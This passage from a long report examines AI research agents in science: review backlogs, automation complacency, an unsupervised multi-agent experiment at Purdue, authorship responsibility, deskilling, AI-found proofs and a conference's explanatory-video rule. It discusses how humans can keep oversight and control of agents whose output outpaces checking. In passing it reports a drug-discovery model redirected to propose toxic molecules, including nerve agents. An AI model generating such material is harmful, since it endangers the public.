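Gusev and Bernal Neira share the concern about hurried announcements but don't think aiming AI at famous problems is itself the harm. Anyone with access to the models can now do it, so they think it's more useful to ask how research institutions should adapt. Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, offers one proposal in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants mathematicians to get academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as they do for proving an open problem. This would reward the part of the work that the medallists fear losing. But if universities started counting explanations, people and machines could learn to produce ones that merely look compelling.

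### What goes missing when nobody judges

Without a judge, a research system can still produce correct results, and many of them may be useful. But it lacks, first, a way to select the useful ones. Tan points out that even if millions of AI-written papers contain real breakthroughs, scientists with limited attention may never find them. Someone who can read only ten of 1,000 unsorted papers will, on average, see one in a hundred of the good ones.

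Automated research may also produce results that don't meet a need. The 50 empty answers to the Erdős problems were valid mathematics, and Aletheia had no way to detect that they didn't address the intended questions. A person who wanted the answers would probably have noticed at once that they were too easy. A drug-discovery system can fail in the same way if it finds a compound that kills a parasite in a dish but that no patient could afford or safely swallow.

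Someone also has to decide when to stop a line of research. Agents can follow rules for abandoning a failing idea during a project, but a project can meet its own measure of success and still not be worth another year of work. Shah, in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science*, adds that some research should not be pursued whatever the optimization function recommends, and fears that scientists may lose the judgement to recognize such cases. People can write known limits into an agent's instructions beforehand, but it is harder to write a rule for a danger or dead end that becomes visible only once the results are in.

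The hardest thing to replace may be the recognition of a valuable find that nobody was looking for. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with the case that no cube is the sum of two other cubes. Gowers wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

The last row is constant. Gowers found that the same thing happens with any power n, and that the constant is n! (1 × 2 × … × n, or 6 for cubes). This did not help to prove the theorem, but it later helped Gowers understand polynomials much better. A program scored only on proving the theorem would have received no credit for the discovery. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) draws a parallel with libraries. He recalls that people looking for one book would often find a better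 one beside it, and says that searching online has largely ended this.

Agents can notice unexpected patterns too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced what it called the first discovery of its new molecular biology laboratory. After 21 hours, a system of 950 Claude agents had found a repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described this pattern before, and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing technique CRISPR. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that the comparison annoyed some biologists. One wrote, in a widely shared post, that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part. Researchers still have to find out what the enzyme does and whether it is useful. The agents saved work by narrowing millions of sequences down to one candidate, but the candidate's importance depends on experiments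 that had not yet been done.

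## When results arrive faster than people can review them

A biologist with one candidate gene can spend a month judging it. If agents deliver a hundred candidates a week, the biologist may still be in charge but only have time to sign them off, as Omar did in the catalyst example. Engineers faced this problem in automated plants and aircraft long before research agents existed.

### The ironies of automation

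The best-known account is *Ironies of Automation*, in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. Designers automate the routine cases and leave operators the rest, which tend to be rare and difficult. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* notes that Bainbridge divided this work into monitoring the system and taking over from it. People find it hard to stay attentive to a system that almost never fails, and they can't take over well if they no longer practise the task.

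*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. An airspeed sensor gave faulty readings, the automatic system handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled. One of the causes listed in the accident report was the lack of any training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

Something similar could happen to the biologist if agents ran the yeast experiments for two years and sent an alert only when a plate looked odd. The odd plates need the most judgement, but by then the biologist would not have looked closely at an ordinary plate for two years.

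Endsley extended the argument to AI in 2023. As da Silva and colleagues summarize it, more capable and adaptive systems are harder to understand, including their limits and biases, but people still have to monitor them and step in when necessary. Monitoring is harder in research than in flying, because a pilot knows what level flight looks like, while researchers often have no right answer to check against.

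People also tend to check reliable systems less. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that both experts and novices become complacent, especially when a system rarely fails. In one experiment, people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, but they still caught fewer errors than people who did the task by hand.

In an experiment with 758 consultants, those who used a language model did much better on tasks it could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it could not. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite this as evidence that a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. Presumably many of the consultants who used the model accepted a wrong answer that they would not have reached alone. A newer model would be wrong less often, but the earlier findings suggest that people would then check it less.

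### Handing over the whole project

Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work on optimization at Purdue University, began 2026 expecting people to stay closely involved in AI research projects. They built several generations of tools in which they set the direction, pointed the agents to the literature and checked each result before the work moved on. None of these tools got far enough for them to judge its results.

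The two researchers then withdrew from the scientific work. They described a scope, which could be a single topic or a whole field, and let the agents collect papers, install software and use the computer freely. Then they asked for progress and told the agents that a publishable result was a milestone and not a reason to stop. A fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. The researchers still decided when to ask for papers or formal proofs and which of the agents' proposed topics to write up, but they supplied no scientific ideas and made no scientific corrections.

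Most of the runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Thousands of agents ran on one machine. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. At the companies' metered prices, the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000. The table shows what the agents had produced by 25 September 2026.

| Area | Subject | Potential papers | Complete drafts | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming | Optimization in which some quantities must be whole numbers | 22 | 14 | 937 |
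| Quantum interior-point methods | Optimization on quantum computers | 15 | 5 | 567 |
| Molecular thermodynamics | Heat and phase changes in systems of many particles | 4 | 1 | 49 |
| Transport theory | How substances move and spread | 2 | 1 | 54 |
| Aggregation kinetics | How particles clump together and break apart | 2 | 1 | 59 |
| Heterogeneous catalysis | Solid catalysts | 8 experimental programmes | None | 33 |

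Most of the claimed advances are ordinary in size. One draft concerns how large a heat bath must be to keep the temperature of N particles steady while two phases, such as liquid and vapour, coexist. Earlier work had shown that a size of order N² is enough, and the draft claims that the true scale for the systems studied is N^(3/2). For 10,000 particles, ignoring constant factors, this would reduce the bath from 100 million units to one million. A few drafts claim larger advances. One of them disproves a published conjecture in optimization, and its main result is proved in Lean.

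### What they checked

Gusev and Bernal Neira have read part of this material and found no major scientific error. That is encouraging, but a small sample can't establish a low error rate. If they had checked ten random drafts and found nothing wrong, the true share of faulty drafts could still be as high as 26 per cent, since at that rate ten random drafts would all be sound about 5 per cent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). They had also not yet checked whether the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts.

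Agents found every error that the two researchers know of before either researcher had looked at the work. In one project, agents wrote software to calculate lower bounds for optimization problems, along with certificates that a separate program could check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. In a later audit, agents found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. When they rechecked the old records, only 188 bounds passed, and a new run then certified 203. The 81 rejected bounds had lacked a valid justification, though none turned out to be false.

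This case shows that agents can correct serious mistakes without help. It also shows that a certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Anyone who had trusted the first report would have been wrong about nearly a third of the certificates.

The review will take much longer than the research did. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume three working days for each of the 45 potential papers and eight experimental programmes:

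53 × 3 = 159 days

or more than seven months of full-time work for one person. They think three days is probably too short for a careful check. The agents had needed only a few weeks, much of which they spent waiting for their usage limits to reset, and they are still running.

The two researchers concluded that their earlier involvement had "mostly made the agents stop and wait". Without it, the agents produced in a day what the supervised tools had never produced. The tools and some of the models had also changed, so this was not a controlled comparison. It also measures only how much the agents produced, not how much of it was correct and useful. But the delay itself is easy to believe, because an agent that finishes a step in ten minutes and then waits until the next morning for approval is idle most of the time.

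### How much time scientists spend checking

The backlog at Purdue came from an unusual experiment, but many scientists already report a milder version of the problem. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46 per cent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI output, and 89 per cent spend more than a tenth.

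This leaves many of the scientists with a real gain, and there is no evidence in the survey that they check too little or too much. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. They also reported a shift towards safer questions. The scientists came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

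More readers could clear a backlog of unreviewed papers, but clearing a backlog of untested hypotheses takes experiments. Codreanu told Hall that somebody has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system to find out what it does. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate AI-generated ideas.

### Ten weeks of a growing backlog

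Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 100 results a week. One researcher reviews five of them, chosen at random, and spends a working day on each. After ten weeks the number of results waiting is

10 × (100 − 5) = 950

If 10 per cent of all results are wrong, about 95 of those awaiting review are wrong. Even if the agents stopped, the researcher would need 190 weeks to review the backlog.

The researcher could instead review all 100 results quickly, spending 24 minutes on each in a 40-hour week. Suppose a careful review catches nine out of ten wrong results and a quick one catches three out of ten.

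| After ten weeks | Five careful reviews a week | 100 quick reviews a week |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 4.5 | 30 |
| Wrong results approved | 0.5 | 70 |
| Results still waiting | 950 | 0 |
| Wrong results among those waiting | 95 | 0 |

Quick reviews clear the backlog and catch more errors, so they look better to a manager. But they also leave 70 wrong results with a researcher's approval, which gives other people little reason to check them again. With careful reviews, anyone can at least see that the remaining 950 results are unreviewed. The researcher is equally in charge in both cases, but their involvement in the second column is largely nominal.

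The damage grows when agents build on unreviewed results. If a new result depends on three earlier ones, and each of the four has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all four are right only

0.9^4 ≈ 0.66

or 66 per cent of the time.

The careful reviews let the laboratory estimate its error rate, but they don't show which of the waiting results are wrong. If the researcher finds five wrong results among the 50, the true rate is probably between 3 and 22 per cent, which would mean that about 30 to 210 of the waiting results are wrong.

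These numbers are invented, but a real system has worked at a comparable pace. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) describe FARS, an automated system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. They built a tool that helps people decide which papers to read, using how new each paper seems and the scores and comments from automated reviews. About three quarters of the 103 papers they analysed scored between 5 and 6, so the scores alone hardly separated them. The tool also points people to the wrong papers if the automated reviews are wrong.

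Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, extrapolates much further and suggests that the gap between output and checking could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. Mo bases this range on how quickly the length of tasks agents can complete has been doubling, and assumes that human checking capacity stays the same. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean more results, and machines can do some of the checking, so the calculation is a poor guide to the size of any future backlog.

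### Trust without reading everything

Gusev and Bernal Neira don't want researchers to become full-time reviewers of machine output. They argue that if careers depended on how much people reviewed, many reviewers would sign off on work they hadn't read, and nobody else could tell. Authors who spent months on a result used to have to understand it to produce it, but agents have removed that safeguard.

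They would rather have each field decide which of three kinds of checking a result needs. The first is mechanical, such as verifying a proof in Lean or repeating a calculation with another program. A proof assistant verified the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, after referees had worked on it for years and could not certify it. The second is review by agents, preferably ones that run on another company's model. The third is review by people. Experts would regularly check a random sample of the results agents had accepted and publish the error rate. If agents judged a kind of result no worse than people did, the field could let agents review it, and return to human review if a later audit went badly.

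Mo proposes a similar division into automated checks, sampling and full human review, with the last reserved for high-stakes claims. Because people can't review everything, both proposals direct their time to where it matters more. But they depend on somebody knowing in advance which claims are important. A lemma that seems minor might get only a quick check, even if 40 other results later depend on it.

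One of the examples in Gusev and Bernal Neira's paper is already out of date. In August 2026, a model at Anthropic proved that more than 66 per cent of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from a previous best of about 42 per cent. By the end of November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. The companies have also released newer versions of the two models that did most of the work at Purdue.

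### Keeping control without keeping up

Gusev and Bernal Neira expect agents to get far ahead of people in some fields, probably starting with mathematics. They think no single institution can slow the agents down, because a laboratory that holds back just leaves the work to others. They therefore want people to aim to stay in control rather than to keep up. No chess player can follow the best chess programs, but people still decide what to use them for.

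In their view, people can stay in control if four conditions hold:

- they can trust results through machine checks and agent review with a known error rate
- they set the goals of a run and can stop it
- enough of them understand the field to check samples, notice shared errors and judge its direction
- safeguards exist wherever a correct result could do harm

The last condition matters because reviewers ordinarily check only whether a result is correct, new and useful. Researchers once redirected a drug-discovery model to look for poisons, and in under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known nerve agents. More accurate predictions would have made this output more dangerous. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest controlling access to laboratories, materials and the largest computers and, when the stakes are high, refusing to rely on results that nobody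 understands. They concede that none of these safeguards is secure.

The second condition is weaker than it sounds. In their own experiment, people set the scope and could stop the runs, but the agents chose the problems. Someone months behind in reading a run's results may also not find a reason to stop it in time.

They want institutions to train more people who understand a field, even though computing time would buy more results for the same money. They admit that they can't yet say what these people will do, since agents may take over auditing and steering too. A university would find it hard to plan a degree course without knowing this.

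### Who answers for the work

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a review in Frontiers in Genetics, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue that human authors must answer for what their agents do. They compare an agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but isn't morally responsible for it, while a parent who should have been watching is. They hold that current agents, like the child, aren't morally responsible for what they do and so can't be authors.

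They give the human authors three duties. Authors should oversee the agent throughout the project, as they would a graduate student who will make mistakes. They should disclose which system they used and what it contributed. After publication, they should answer questions, share data, correct errors and respond to any allegation of misconduct.

The third duty could have serious consequences. Resnik and colleagues would hold the scientist responsible if an agent invents data. They consider it reckless to do research with AI without reviewing its output, and US federal rules on research misconduct cover reckless acts as well as intentional ones. They acknowledge that a misconduct charge on this basis would be unprecedented, and that institutions need guidance on the difference between recklessness and negligence.

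One objection to holding scientists responsible for their AI agents' work is that senior scientists don't usually take full responsibility for their students' misconduct. But a student can be blamed and an agent can't, so excusing the scientist would leave nobody responsible. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* calls this a "responsibility gap" and mentions specialists in validating AI as one possible remedy. The laboratory in the example would need 20 full-time reviewers to keep up with its results.

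A project may have no eligible author if agents did nearly all the work and people only read the paper. Resnik and colleagues say that people should take a larger part from the start, and that those who haven't could still audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment. This is sensible advice for one paper, but following it for the 45 potential papers from Purdue would require the months of work that nobody has yet done.

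Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that a human name adds much protection in such cases. They write that a responsible person who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". The disagreement is partly about what it means to answer for a result. A laboratory head can accept the blame for 1,000 unread results, correct the record and pay for the damage, and the threat of blame may lead other heads to run fewer agents. But nobody can explain why an unread result should be believed. Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, describes authorship as less about writing a paper than about authorizing it as a fair representation of the evidence. Someone who hasn't examined the evidence can't honestly give that authorization.

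Even without AI, a physics paper from a large collaboration may have thousands of authors, none of whom could check all of it. But as Mo points out, each contributor can explain their own part and face consequences for misconduct. When agents do the work and nobody reviews it, there may be parts that no person can explain.

Gusev and Bernal Neira did not authorize work they had not checked. They released the drafts as unedited machine output, took responsibility for their description of it, and plan to submit only the results that survive their own review. This is more honest than putting their names on 22 unread papers, and it satisfies the duty to disclose but not the duty to oversee, at least as Resnik and colleagues define it.

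Scientists can also take responsibility for a checking process, much as a factory manager takes responsibility for products that nobody has tested individually. They can state how they chose which results to check, how many errors they found and what remains unchecked. Mo wants papers to name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution, but many results would have no such person to name.

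Leaving some results unreviewed may be acceptable for a bound in optimization theory that other researchers can test before they use it, but not for a drug dose, because a low average error rate doesn't help the patient who receives the wrong dose. Somebody has to review that result before a doctor relies on it, however many others are waiting.

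## Skills and understanding when machines do the work

A person who reviews a machine's result needs the skill to judge it and, ideally, an understanding of why it is true. People can lose either one and keep the other. A biologist who hasn't looked closely at a yeast plate for two years may miss an unusual one, even though biologists understand yeast as well as ever. A number theorist whose skills are intact may receive a correct proof that nobody can follow. Losing a skill affects every later result the person judges, while a gap in understanding concerns one result and may close when somebody explains it.

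### How routine work builds judgement

Much research skill is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. A student can read in a protocol that contaminated wells should be discarded, but learns to recognize contamination by handling hundreds of plates, most of them normal. An odd plate stands out only to someone who has seen many normal ones. Students also mix nutrients badly and remember what happened to the growth curve. Years later, this helps them guess whether a hypothesis has failed or somebody has made a mistake in the experiment. If robots fill the plates and an agent reads them, the student may get better data but misses most of this practice.

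Mathematicians learn in a similar way from reading difficult proofs. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes that human proofs keep some "natural friction" where the author struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers can see from this friction where to slow down, and Tao considers it one of the main ways a field passes on tacit knowledge. As a young and very frustrated reader, Tao worked through papers by Jean Bourgain, came to understand how Bourgain thought, and eventually sought those papers out. When AI polishes a proof, the hard steps can look as easy as the routine ones, which makes the proof hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

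Newcomers are more at risk than experts when machines do the work. An expert who delegates may lose some skill, like the plant operators Bainbridge described, but can still compare the machine's output with many remembered cases. A newcomer who delegates from the first day never acquires the skill and has nothing to compare the output with. The newcomer may not notice this gap, because the results look as good as an expert's. Agents are also good at running experiments, writing code and cleaning data, which are often the first tasks supervisors give students.

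One early-career biologist interviewed by Ai2 limits their AI use while learning skills they hope to teach future students. Another researcher asked whether a correct result is enough if the person who produced it learned nothing. It may be enough for a company that wants a catalyst, but a doctoral project is also supposed to train a scientist. The biologist's restraint could hurt their career, since students who delegate more to AI may publish more, and employers can count papers more easily than they can assess skills.

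The problem has reached mathematics too. Tristan Buckmaster worked with AI agents for about a year on the equations of fluid flow. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that such work now takes one person with a language model about a month, and that Buckmaster thinks this speed and its consequences for training students matter more than the results. Students can still learn from problems that a machine has solved, as they do from textbook exercises. But they can't easily publish the answers, so they have less reason to work on these problems if their degree depends on publishing new results.

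Researchers can lose some skills without their work suffering, as chemists did when most stopped blowing their own glassware. The loss matters if people need the skill to check the machine or to take over when it fails. Automation may leave more time for teaching, and Ai2 mentions mentoring as one way researchers could use the hours they save.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Some of the best-measured evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

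Four centres in Poland introduced such a system at the end of 2021. It was then active only on some days, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before and after the system was introduced. The comparison left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

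| | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. The later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, but were slightly younger. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

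The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, during the study, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 of the examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors or healthier patients could have produced the same drop.

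The rate with AI is also puzzling. In earlier randomized trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so the rate should have been about 36 per cent if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed. It was 25.3 per cent, slightly below the rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit because exposure to AI had already weakened the unassisted work used for comparison. Another possibility is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

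Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone with 28 years of experience is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. Poor attention would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the detection rates don't show which occurred. On average, doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, which are the more dangerous kind.

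The evidence gives reason to worry about experienced people, but it comes from one visual task. It doesn't show what happens to beginners, who have no earlier detection rate for comparison. To measure that, a university could randomly assign students to analyse their first datasets with or without an agent, then ask all of them to find planted errors unaided.

### Discovery without understanding

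In 2022 Mario Krenn and colleagues distinguished scientific discovery from scientific understanding. As Douglas explains it, an opaque model may produce a real discovery, such as a compound that kills a parasite, without giving people any new understanding.

Douglas also summarizes four concerns that Humphreys raised in 2020, in *Why Automated Science Should Be Cautiously Welcomed*:

- understanding: people may understand less of the world if researchers don't understand how automated science works
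- error: people who don't understand the science they are using are more likely to make mistakes
- application: people may find fewer uses for science they don't understand
- creativity: science needs a creativity that machines can't reproduce

Humphreys still cautiously welcomed automated science. The concerns about understanding, error and application are compatible with that view because they become less serious if people can explain the machine's results later. Doctors have often used treatments before anyone could explain them. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and patients benefited in the meantime.

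### Three results from 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test these concerns because a machine can prove a theorem before anyone understands why it is true. Three results from 2026 differ greatly in how quickly an explanation followed.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a set of formulas that anyone can check by calculation. The calculation shows that the conjecture is false, but not how someone might have thought of the formulas. On 21 July, Tao published an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, which *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites.

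The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials that take yes-or-no inputs and always give a value between 0 and 1. The influence of an input measures how much the value tends to change when that input flips. The conjecture is that if the polynomial has a low degree and its value varies enough, at least one input has considerable influence. If this is true, an ordinary computer could read the most influential input, fix its value in the polynomial and repeat. A quantum computer then couldn't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

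On 6 November, the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof found by a research system running a non-public Anthropic model, in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Four theorists explain the proof in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which is dated the next day, so they had presumably received the proof before it was announced. They divide the argument into four main steps and connect each to existing mathematics, accepting a weaker numerical bound than the original to make the key ideas easier to see. They used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof.

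The AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture may be more valuable for its explanation than for confirming that the conjecture is true. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that most experts already doubted that the kind of quantum speedup it rules out existed. They would have learned little from confirmation alone, but the proof's method may help them with other problems.

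The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to understand. Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a written explanation. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

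Much of the proof's length was avoidable. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge held back a written version of about 60,000 pages because it was unreadable, and guessed that most of the material would prove unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines, about four times as long as the compact one, so a shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to understand.

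Mathematicians are also writing explanations in ordinary mathematical language. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It reduces the theorem to 13 hypotheses in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dated 2 December, gives a short derivation that still lacks one of the bounds it needs. Twelve days after the release, people could therefore follow parts of the argument but not yet all of it.

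### How the four concerns fared

The Riemann proof supports the concern about understanding, at least for now. The evidence on error is mixed. Lean removed nearly all doubt about whether the theorem is true, but people can still misunderstand what it means. Aaronson told readers that the new result doesn't rule out quantum computers' advantage or change how engineers build the machines, despite what they may have read on social media. People misread theorems with human proofs too, so this kind of error is not specific to automated science.

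Some applications don't depend on understanding the proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a test for prime numbers that is guaranteed to work if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. If a number n is not prime, at least one of the trial numbers up to

2 (ln n)²

will reveal it, according to a later refinement by Eric Bach. For a number with 100 digits, that means at most about 106,000 trials. Alpöge and Claude's proof covers the version of the hypothesis that the test needs, so the guarantee now holds even for people who can't follow a line of the proof. Mathematicians had prepared this use decades earlier, however, by working out what would follow if the hypothesis were true.

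New uses of a theorem are more likely than known ones to need an explanation. Tao argues that many applications of mathematics become feasible only once mathematicians have fully understood the underlying theory. If so, Humphreys's concern applies more to uses that nobody has thought of yet than to those already known.

Of these concerns, the hardest to defend now is that machines can't contribute anything creative to mathematics. Douglas notes that even before these proofs, evolutionary algorithms, which combine and select candidate designs, often produced surprising solutions. The Lean communities expect to find new ideas in the Riemann proof, and Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", though Alpöge had guided the earlier work, so Claude was not creating alone.

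### Lost or delayed

For famous results, understanding seems to be delayed rather than lost. Hundreds of mathematicians came to a lecture on the Riemann proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. With so many capable people interested, and AI to help them, they will probably find a full explanation.

Less famous results may never get an expert's attention. Tao notes that the database of Erdős problems already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to vouch for them, and several submitters said they weren't qualified to. A proof like this might stay in the database for decades without anyone learning anything from it.

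Tao describes five stages through which a solution should pass. Somebody finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, which means working it into their own research. Finally, it enters the textbooks, often with a better proof and clear connections to related results. Tao considers this last stage the slowest, the most valuable and the hardest to speed up with AI. If machines accelerate only the early stages, a backlog of proofs builds up at the later ones.

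AI can shorten some of the delay in understanding a proof, as it did for Blanc and colleagues. A future model may write an explanation as good as theirs within an hour of finding a proof. But a reader who has never struggled with a proof may think they understand the explanation because it reads smoothly. If researchers lose their skills, they could therefore fail to understand some proofs at all, rather than just understand them late. Blanc and colleagues could connect the new proof to earlier work because they already knew the field.

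The delay could also affect AI models. Tao points out that they learned mathematics from theories that people had organized and simplified over centuries. Later models may learn from machine-checked proofs instead, so they might not need new textbooks, but nobody yet knows whether they would learn as much from such proofs.

### The STOC video rule

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 to ask authors to show that they understand their own results. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Authors who lack that understanding probably couldn't explain their result well or say why they studied the problem and what to do next. These abilities are practical tests of understanding, and a correct proof alone doesn't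 demonstrate any of them.

Each STOC submission needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the earlier work, the main ideas and the difficulties. The *Author Video Instructions* require the author to be visible. AI may help with the slides and the editing, but it can't give the talk. The organizers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Authors must also put their names on their submissions, disclose how they used AI and submit no more than five papers each. The organizers publish the papers but not the videos.

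Reviewers still evaluate mainly the paper and don't have to watch the video of the talk. But they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits, so even a correct and important result can be rejected if its authors can't explain it. The video is meant to restore some of the safeguard that was lost when authors no longer had to understand a result to produce it.

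The public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Having one person watch a 25-minute video for each paper would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is a lot of work but possible, and far less than checking every proof by hand.

The video rule has gaps. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, raises the concern that judging papers by their videos will hurt people who aren't native English speakers. It also considers that AI might write the script, but predicts that viewers will notice. An author could still rehearse an explanation without being able to answer questions about it, and viewers can't question a recording. Only one author has to appear, so a co-author may understand much less.

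STOC describes the rules as experiments and won't announce its decisions to authors until 1 February 2027. If reviewers reject a correct paper because of its talk, the paper will still be public, and someone else can work out the explanation its authors couldn't give.

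## Whether more human involvement gives better research

The evidence that human involvement improves automated research is weak, because hardly any experiment has varied that involvement while keeping everything else the same. A talk can show that an author understands a result, but not that the author's involvement made it better. Many researchers still believe that people improve automated research, and the cases of faulty scorers and misread diffraction patterns make this plausible.

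### What a fair test needs

Suppose Vera, the chemist from the catalyst example, wants to know whether a person's review of an agent's plan helps. Vera would give two groups of runs the same question, model and budget. In one group, a chemist would review the plan before the first experiment, and in the other, the agent would go ahead alone. If the chemist also edited the reports, Vera couldn't tell whether the review or the editing had helped. The budget should include the cost of the chemist's time, since the same money could buy the other group extra runs.

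One run of each kind would not be enough, because agents given the same instructions often do different things. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes a system for research on machine-learning theory, says that a convincing evaluation needs repeated runs, a log of every human intervention, reruns of the experiments and expert assessment. Failed runs have to count too, because otherwise a method that finishes only the easy projects will look good.

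The judges shouldn't know which papers had human help. The developers of The AI Scientist came close to this when they submitted its papers to a workshop whose reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026). Using language models as reviewers instead would introduce another bias. Ding and colleagues cite audits in which such reviewers overrated papers written by language models and rewarded confident overclaiming. A model reviewer might therefore mark a paper down because a person had toned down its claims.

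Bisht and colleagues cite Bianchi and colleagues' report on the Agents4Science conference as "a controlled study" showing that the best work came from collaboration between people and AI, and that quality fell under full automation. The conference was not an experiment, because authors chose how much to leave to AI. The difference in acceptance could also be due to chance.

### Agent Laboratory with and without a co-pilot

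*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) includes an early comparison of two modes. In autonomous mode, a person supplies the research idea and agents do the rest. In co-pilot mode, the person also reviews the work at the end of each stage, and either lets the agents continue or has them repeat the stage with advice.

Ten doctoral students rated 15 autonomous papers, five from each of three models. Other researchers used co-pilot mode to write two papers each, one on a topic of their choice and one on a topic from a list. Outside researchers rated these papers. The co-pilot papers relied almost entirely on o1-mini, so the fairest comparison is with the autonomous papers from the same model.

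| | Autonomous, o1-mini | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.38 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.7 | 2.38 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.63 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.2 | 2.13 |

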